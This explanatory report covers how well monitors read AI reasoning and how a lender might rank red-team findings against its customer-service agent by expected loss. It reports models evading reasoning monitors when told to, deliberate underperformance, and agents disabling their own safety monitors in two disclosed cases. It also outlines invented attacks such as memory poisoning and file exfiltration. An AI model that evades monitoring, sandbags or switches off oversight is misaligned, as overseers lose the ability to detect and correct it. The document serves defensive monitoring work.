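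OpenAI also found that using more computing power can make models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its new reasoning also helped.

To see whether training reduces monitorability, Guan and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at successive points during reinforcement learning. Average monitorability scores rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip midway through the Codex Max run. OpenAI concluded that training at this scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but it had tested only two runs. It also tries not to reward or penalise reasoning directly, so the result covers the side effects of ordinary training, not the effects of including a monitor's verdict in the reward.

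The researchers also checked whether their tests would detect deliberate damage to a model's monitorability. They rewarded one smaller model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score fell sharply. They penalised another for mentioning three specific topics, and its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a narrow loss like this can barely change the average.

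Redwood warns that the accidental grading might have taught a model to stop mentioning harmful goals without changing its monitorability score. The affected grader saw 1.5% of training attempts. If a model mentioned harmful goals in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the reward only when it did, the penalty would apply to 15 in every million training attempts. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern about deploying the models.

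Noise can also make a monitorability score fall. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found this in the o3 run, where monitorability seemed to drop on a test of deliberate underperformance. By late in training, the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, but the researchers had kept every question on which the intervention appeared to work, including those where the apparent effect was due to chance. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether to keep a question and the other 40% to score it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same two-stage method to compare the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash.

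### GPT-6 Astra's lower scores

By September 2026, the results were more worrying. On an expanded version of the same suite, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrows when Astra writes more, but it remains on some tests. In one medical test, for example, the patient's opinion shifts Astra's answers while its reasoning gives what looks like an independent justification.

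Astra also depends less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. However, Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. But more control doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of rule and the test.

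OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much control. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. If so, the decline in monitorability is probably not a response to a monitor's verdict. Anwar and colleagues show that monitorability can also fall without such a verdict. When they trained a model to reason more briefly, the average rating of its reasoning on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

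OpenAI also tested how well Astra can evade monitoring when told to. In one test of deliberate underperformance, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases for Astra, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. These results measure Astra's ability to evade monitoring, not how often it would try to on its own.

### Action logs and reasoning text

An agent that leaves a plan out of its reasoning still has to call the email tool to email a file. A complete action log should therefore lose less evidence than reasoning does when a model changes. Astra did score higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but OpenAI attributed some of the gains on individual tests to the monitor's mistakes about Sol or to very small numbers of cases. In another test, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding its violations.

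Actions are also poor evidence of intent, as METR found for deliberate underperformance in its MALT dataset. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitoring caught almost no cases from either model, even with access to the reasoning.

The action scores also depend on the monitor receiving the tool calls and their results. The lender's default traces omit the email's address and attachment, so its monitor would do worse. The experiments that deliberately rewarded obscurity targeted the agent's reasoning, so they can't show whether an agent rewarded for triggering few action-based flags would learn to act less conspicuously.

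In most of the tests, OpenAI checked only the monitor's verdict. In one sabotage test, it also checked whether its production system would give the case top priority, which pages the security team. The production system sometimes did not, although a more sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. A model that is easy to monitor in principle can therefore still cause a silent failure.

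In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled or weakened its monitoring in two cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. These cases are serious, but they aren't evidence that the agents learned to avoid monitoring. To show that, OpenAI would need to find that such behaviour became more common as training progressed, and that a monitor's verdicts or information about the monitor had influenced the training. Two incidents can't establish a trend, and an agent that is careless about permissions might switch off a monitor as readily as any other software that gets in its way.

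### How repairs can distort the ranking

A ranking of findings can become misleading even if the agent never changes. In an invented example, the lender has 40 known attacks. It puts 20 in its replay set and holds back the other 20. After each replay, its staff write rules for the attacks the monitor missed.

| | Caught in the replay set | Caught in the held-back set |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repairs | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
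| After one round | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| After two rounds | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| After three rounds | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

At first, the 12 missed attacks are near the top of the lender's ranking. Each repair moves some of them down, and after three rounds no finding on the list has a detection problem. But the monitor still misses more than half of the attacks that nobody has written a rule for. The repairs are worth making, but it is a mistake to use the same attacks to choose the repairs and to measure the result. OpenAI similarly first used the same samples to select and score its test questions.

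*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI found new failures that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations, which cover only the kinds of failure it had already found.

### Four defences

The most direct defence is to keep monitors' verdicts out of training. A policy alone is not enough, since both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally let graders see models' reasoning. OpenAI found its mistakes after building a system that automatically detects when reasoning is being graded. The lender should likewise track where its flags go and agree with its supplier on how the supplier may use them.

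This has a drawback, because flagged records are some of the best examples of what a model should stop doing. It also doesn't remove the risk. Anwar and colleagues cite research in which training on outputs alone led a model to obscure its reasoning on new tasks. Redwood warns that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that can't be monitored.

Testing on held-back attacks shows whether repairs work beyond the cases that prompted them. The lender should hold back whole kinds of attack, because a near copy of an attack in the replay set tests almost nothing new. Someone outside the team that tunes the monitor should keep the held-back attacks. When OpenAI tests whether Astra refuses harmful requests, it similarly takes half of the prompts from an attacker model that it did not use to produce training data.

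Twenty held-back attacks are too few for a precise estimate. If the monitor catches nine, its true flag rate could be from about 23% to 68%. If it catches 45 out of 100, the range is about 35% to 55%. Once staff have seen a held-back attack and repaired the gap, the attack belongs in the replay set, and the red team has to supply a new one.

Independent signals should come from different kinds of record. Two language models that read the same reasoning may both miss what it omits, but the lender's mail server records every address regardless of what the agent writes. Suppose a reasoning monitor misses 30% of misdirected emails and a rule on the mail server misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 12% get past both. If a new model's reasoning is so uninformative that the monitor misses 80%, 32% get past both, still far fewer than would get past the monitor alone. OpenAI is considering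 monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. These could help when written reasoning is missing, though a developer could make them unreliable too by training the model against them.

Finally, a company should track detection across model versions. For each new version, it should re-run the same situations with the same monitor and measure how often the monitor flags known misbehaviour from the reasoning alone, the actions alone and the full record. It should compare these rates with the number of flags in a similar amount of live traffic.

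| Flags in live traffic | Flag rate on known misbehaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Steady | The agent behaves better |
| Fewer | Lower | Better behaviour, weaker detection or both |
| Steady | Lower | The agent misbehaves more, and the monitor misses the increase |
| More | Steady | The agent behaves worse |

Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI will report monitorability for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. They have also added results for several older models. But OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the main monitor in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol for Astra, so the published scores aren't directly comparable.

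## Four findings ranked by expected loss

Once a company has replayed its red team's attacks through its current monitoring, it has an estimated detection rate for each finding. To rank the findings, it also has to estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm a timely response would avoid. The expected yearly loss combines these estimates:

Expected yearly loss = chance of attack × (detection probability × loss if caught + (1 − detection probability) × loss if missed)

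The chance of attack is the chance that someone successfully carries it out in a given year. "Caught" means a reviewer escalated the attack in time to limit the harm. We can multiply probabilities by sums of money because both, unlike ordinal ratings, have a true zero and equal steps.

The formula describes a small event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. CIS's *Creating Event Trees to Help Measure Control Effectiveness* recommends using these diagrams for security controls and measuring the failure probabilities over time.

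### The lender's ranking

Suppose the lender's red team has four findings against its customer-service agent:

- A: The agent emails out a large batch of customer files as an attachment. Reviewers usually respond quickly, but the files have already gone.
- B: The agent sends a stranger a link to customer files. The lender could disable the link, but the monitor usually scores the email too low to alert anyone.
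- C: Customers trick the agent into refunding small fees. This is common and cheap, and staff nearly always notice.
- D: A false entry in the agent's memory makes it give some customers a fraudster's account number for their repayments. The logs contain the replies, but nothing flags them.

The lender replays each attack 20 times into the live review queue. Reviewers escalate A 18 times, B twice, C 19 times and D never. These results and all other inputs below are invented, and losses are in thousands of dollars.

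| Finding | Chance of attack | Detection probability | Loss if caught | Loss if missed | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 400 | 1,000 | 46 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 | 600 | 54.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 5 | 40 | 3.4 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 100 | 800 | 40 |

For B, the calculation is 0.10 × (0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 600) = 54.5. Two simpler rankings would give different orders.

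| Ranked by | Order |
|---|---|
| Highest loss if missed | A, D, B, C |
| Lowest detection probability | D, B, A, C |
| Highest expected yearly loss | B, A, D, C |

A ranks first by loss if missed, even though reviewers catch it nine times out of ten, while D ranks first by detection despite being half as likely as B. Detection is a particularly poor guide on its own. For example, if reviewers caught only 5% of the refund tricks, C would move up to second place by detection, ahead of B, but its expected loss would be only about 19.

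### Separate lists for detection and prevention

A high expected loss doesn't tell the lender what to repair. Rearranging the formula helps, because it separates the loss that would remain with perfect detection from the loss that missed attacks add:

Expected yearly loss = chance × loss if caught + chance × (1 − detection probability) × (loss if missed − loss if caught)

| Finding | Loss with perfect detection | Added by missed attacks | Saved by raising detection to 0.90 |
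|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 0 (already at 0.90) |
| B | 5 | 49.5 | 44 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0 (already above 0.90) |
| D | 5 | 35 | 31.5 |

The lender therefore needs two repair lists, one for detection, led by B and D, and one for prevention, led by A. A leads the prevention list because even perfect detection would leave 40 of its expected annual loss of 46. Requiring an employee to approve large attachments would reduce that loss by 23 if it halved the chance of A.

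The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a method for analysing how security controls reduce losses, also separates prevention from detection and response. One working preventive control can be enough to stop a loss. Detection requires a record, a review of it and the ability to recognise what is wrong, and it reduces the loss only if a response follows. An item on the detection list may therefore need several fixes before losses fall.

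Two repairs to the same finding can save less together than the sum of what each would save alone. Halving the chance of B would save about 27, and raising its detection to 0.90 would save 44, but doing both would save about 49, not 71, because there would be fewer attacks left to detect. The lender should recalculate expected losses after each repair. Once it has raised detection for B and D, their expected losses fall to 10.5 and 8.5, and A's is the largest by far.

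The cost of the repair matters too. Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a doctoral dissertation on manufacturing, ranks failures by how much a repair would save, minus its cost. If fixing D cost 40 and fixing B cost 10, the lender would recover the cost of B's repair within three months, but D's only after more than a year.

Adding a check is often cheaper than removing a fault. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, a study of equipment in a healthcare training centre, recommends starting with a new check whenever poor detection makes a failure's score high. In one planned repair, staff would confirm that a recording exists before they release the room. The same advice suits B and D, but another check for A would waste the lender's money.

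### How much 20 misses can prove

Reviewers missed D in all 20 replays, but its detection probability may not be zero. If that probability is *d* and the replays are independent, the chance of 20 misses in a row is (1 − *d*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *d* is about 0.14, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the detection probability is at most about 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, the lender would need 59 misses in a row.

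The usual textbook error bar would wrongly suggest certainty, because its width depends on √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of trials, and so shrinks to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real benchmark with 20 questions. In the paper's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with this method, even with 100 data points. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which remains usable for small samples, or a Bayesian one.

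Wilson intervals for the lender's other findings give these ranges of expected loss, with the chances and losses held fixed. The range for D uses the 14% limit.

| Finding | Escalated | Plausible detection probability | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 42 to 58 |
| B | 2 of 20 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 43 to 58 |
| C | 19 of 20 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 3 to 7 |
| D | 0 of 20 | 0 to 0.14 | 35 to 40 |

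A and B are effectively tied, and the lender shouldn't argue about which comes first. D stays third across its whole range, so replaying it more would be a poor use of time. The repair lists are more stable than the ranking. Whatever the exact rates, better detection would save much more on B than on A.

### Why the replays need variants

The 14% limit assumes 20 independent trials, but 20 replays of one record are not independent. A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, so 20 misses contain no more information than one. A language model monitor's verdicts may vary, but their average still describes only that record. Reviewers may also recognise an email they have already seen several times.

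Suppose monitoring always catches half of the possible versions of D and never catches the other half, so the true detection probability is 50%. If the lender picks one version at random and replays it 20 times, it has an even chance of recording 20 misses and concluding that the probability is below 14%. If it instead picks 20 versions at random and replays each once, the chance of 20 misses is about one in a million.

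Research on language models describes the same problem in statistical terms. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses eight responses to each of 200 prompts, and explains that more responses per prompt average out the randomness of generation but not the variation between prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation between items, between wordings of the prompt and between repeated runs. Averaging over more runs reduces only the variation between runs.

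Slightly different copies don't fully solve the problem. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models as judges, notes that items drawn from the same source record are not independent, so intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow. Correcting for this changed none of its conclusions, but it could matter for the lender. If the lender makes five near copies of each of four versions of D, the 20 replays could provide as little information as four independent trials. Four misses out of four are compatible with a detection probability of up to 53%.

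Security testers have the same difficulty with ordinary attacks. SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) explains that one test is a poor measure of detection coverage because different tools can carry out the same behaviour in different ways. An article from Enterprise Security Tech describes a technique with 2.4 million variants and recommends testing a representative sample. For D, the lender could vary the customer, the wording of the reply, the length of the conversation and the point at which the false account number appears. Changes that affect what the agent does next will require re-runs.

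Real cases can provide another estimate if two people check the same work. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) reports such data from a radiotherapy clinic. The first check caught eight dose calculation errors, and the second caught two that the first had missed. If each check catches the same share of the errors that reach it, that share is 1 − 2 ÷ 8, or 75%. There were then about 11 errors in total, and the chance of an error passing both checks is 0.25², or about 6%. An expert panel had estimated this chance at about 2%, and the data include too few errors to rule that out.

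The lender could have a second reviewer recheck records that the first passed. This would overestimate detection if both reviewers tended to miss the same attacks, and it wouldn't cover attacks that never reach a reviewer.

### Guessed losses and false precision

Replays measure only one of the four inputs. The lender has to get the other three from past incidents, legal and repair costs, and judgement. In *Modelling cyber risk*, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, Rohan Amin, calls estimates of a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

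That is a good reason to distrust the decimal places, but a severity rating of 8 out of 10 is also a guess, and it is harder to check. With amounts of money, the lender can work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change a decision. A would overtake B if A's loss when caught were 495 instead of 400, and D would overtake B if D's yearly chance were 7% instead of 5%. Both errors are easy to make. C would need losses about twelve times as large to match D. The lender can safely leave C until later, but the order of the other three is a matter of judgement.

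Reporting the results as "about 50, about 50, about 40 and under 10" would be more honest than reporting them as 54.5, 46, 40 and 3.4. A single total also doesn't show which guess matters most, so the inputs should stay next to it.

The gap between the loss if caught and the loss if missed deserves the most attention, because it determines what better detection is worth. Kim and colleagues cite a radiotherapy report that makes a similar point, that a failure's severity may depend on whether anyone detects it.

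Real figures for this gap are scarce. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports an average breach cost of $4.99 million. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches contained within 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, while longer ones cost $5.65 million, about 31% more. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed, but larger and more complicated breaches may take longer to find. The under-200-day group also includes breaches that lasted months, so the comparison can't show how much a response within ten minutes would save.

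Still, a 31% gap is far smaller than the twelvefold gap assumed for B. If a missed type B attack cost 600 and a caught one about 460, raising detection to 0.90 would save only about 11 a year instead of 44, and B would belong mainly on the prevention list.

### Loud disasters and late alerts

Expected loss can understate the importance of a disaster that is rare and easy to detect. Suppose a fifth attack has a one in 1,000 chance each year, reviewers would catch it 95% of the time, and it would cost 5,000 if caught and 20,000 if missed. Its expected loss is 5.75, far below D's 40. But if losing 3,000 would bankrupt the lender, this attack would do so even if reviewers caught it.

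An average is a poor guide to a loss that would end the company, though it is a sensible guide to losses the company can absorb many times over. The lender should therefore set a loss limit before ranking the findings. Any finding whose loss would exceed that limit even if caught should go to the top of the prevention list, whatever its detection probability. Older rules in the car industry treated the highest severity ratings similarly.

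Late detection is easier to handle within the formula. If an alert comes too late to reduce the harm, the attack counts as missed. If no realistic response could be fast enough, the loss if caught equals the loss if missed, so better detection doesn't reduce the expected loss.

The FAIR Institute compares how often someone reviews the data with a loss's "velocity", the time from its start to its maximum. Hourly reviews can greatly reduce a loss that builds up over days, but reviews every few days do little about one that builds up over hours. Real attacks unfold over very different timescales. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time attackers spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14. It also describes attackers who hand their access to a second group, sometimes in under 30 seconds, so an alert that looks minor can quickly become a major compromise.

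Many losses grow gradually, and for these, classifying attacks only as caught or missed is too crude. For B, the lender could use three outcomes: a loss of 50 if it disables the link within ten minutes, 300 if it does so within a day, and 600 after that. Suppose repaired monitoring would lead to these outcomes in 60%, 30% and 10% of attacks. The expected loss would be 0.10 × (0.60 × 50 + 0.30 × 300 + 0.10 × 600), or 18. Assigning a loss of 50 to every attack caught within a day would give 10.5 and overstate the benefit of the repair.

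### A version without probabilities

A team that has run each attack only once and has no basis for estimating losses can sort its findings by severity, then by the stage at which detection failed. Sorting by severity first keeps an undetected minor attack from ranking above a serious one.

| Stage at which detection failed | What to repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing recorded the action | Logging |
| The record never reached monitoring | The connection to monitoring |
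| Nothing flagged the record | The rule or monitor |
| The flag never reached a person | The threshold or filter |
| A reviewer dismissed the alert | Instructions, context or workload |
| The response came too late | Staffing, or a control that blocks the action |

Among findings of equal severity, the team can start at the top of the table, because a missing record also prevents later investigation or replay. This is a rule of thumb, since a missed attack does the same harm at any stage. If a repair lower in the table takes five minutes, the team should do it right away and then test the attack again.

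If a serious attack does most of its damage even when reviewers respond promptly, it belongs on a separate prevention list. For the lender, A, B and D are serious. D comes first on the detection list because nothing flags it, and B comes second because its flags rarely reach a person. A goes on the prevention list, and C is left for later. The formula gives the same lists, except that it puts B ahead of D.

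Simulated attacks give some idea of where such a team will find most of its problems. SecurityBrief US reports results from the security company Picus showing that organisations logged 58% of simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. This means 42% of the attacks left no log and, if every alert came from a logged attack, another 44% left a log but no alert. The sample is large, with more than 338 million simulated attacks in the first half of 2026, according to Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. But it includes only Picus's customers, and the company sells this kind of testing.

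### Published tests of similar rankings

No published study appears to have ranked red-team findings against AI agents by expected loss and then checked the ranking against later incidents. The closest evidence comes from manufacturing and medicine, where no adversary picks failures for being hard to detect.

Engineers have proposed similar formulas for decades. Brennan traces the idea to Gilchrist, who in 1993 multiplied the cost of a failure by the number of units produced, the probability of failure and the probability that the failure reaches the customer. Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, apply probability and cost to whole scenarios, from cause to effects. Gilchrist's formula counts no loss when someone catches the failure, so it would greatly understate the loss from the lender's finding A.

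von Ahsen (2008), in *Cost‐oriented failure mode and effects analysis*, developed a method that includes the cost of failures found before they reach the customer. By Brennan's account, a trial at a car-parts supplier produced a different order from the traditional risk priority number (RPN). The users found the formula too difficult, however, and the method had to fall back on ranks for the probabilities. A security team may do the same if it has to fill in four uncertain numbers for each of several hundred findings.

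Brennan compared three rankings of 63 possible failures in an aircraft part. The three failures with the highest RPNs weren't worth the cost of repair, because they were unlikely and expensive to fix. Repairs chosen by RPN would save an estimated $2.9 million over ten years, compared with $4.2 million for repairs chosen by net savings. But Brennan calculated these totals from the same estimates used to rank repairs by net savings, so that ranking was almost certain to show larger savings, and the comparison isn't an independent test.

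The manufacturer then carried out the top three repairs, which is a better test of the estimates. One repair failed because the engineers had misidentified the cause. Finding and fixing the real cause raised the cost of that repair from the expected $50,800 to $214,000. The next 42 parts had no failures. The savings estimates were therefore useful but fallible. Nobody tried the RPN ranking on a comparable product.

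Hospital studies have compared rankings with real incidents, with discouraging results. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams score the ways the use of two antibiotics could go wrong. The teams' severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with those in the hospitals' incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds the teams hadn't listed, and seven of those were missed doses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* similarly reports that a local radiotherapy analysis had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

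Both studies tested ordinal scores, and incident reports are incomplete, so the results don't show that expected loss would do as badly. But no formula can rank an attack that isn't on the list, so the lender should compare its list with real incidents at least once a year and add any attacks the red team didn't think of.

Research on FAIR-CAM is at an earlier stage. The method has "so far remained theoretical", according to the abstract of *Control Physiology*, which presents the first simulation of how FAIR-CAM's controls interact, including during a ransomware attack on a hospital. Records of real losses are needed to show whether the resulting priorities are right, because a simulation can only show what follows from the method's assumptions.
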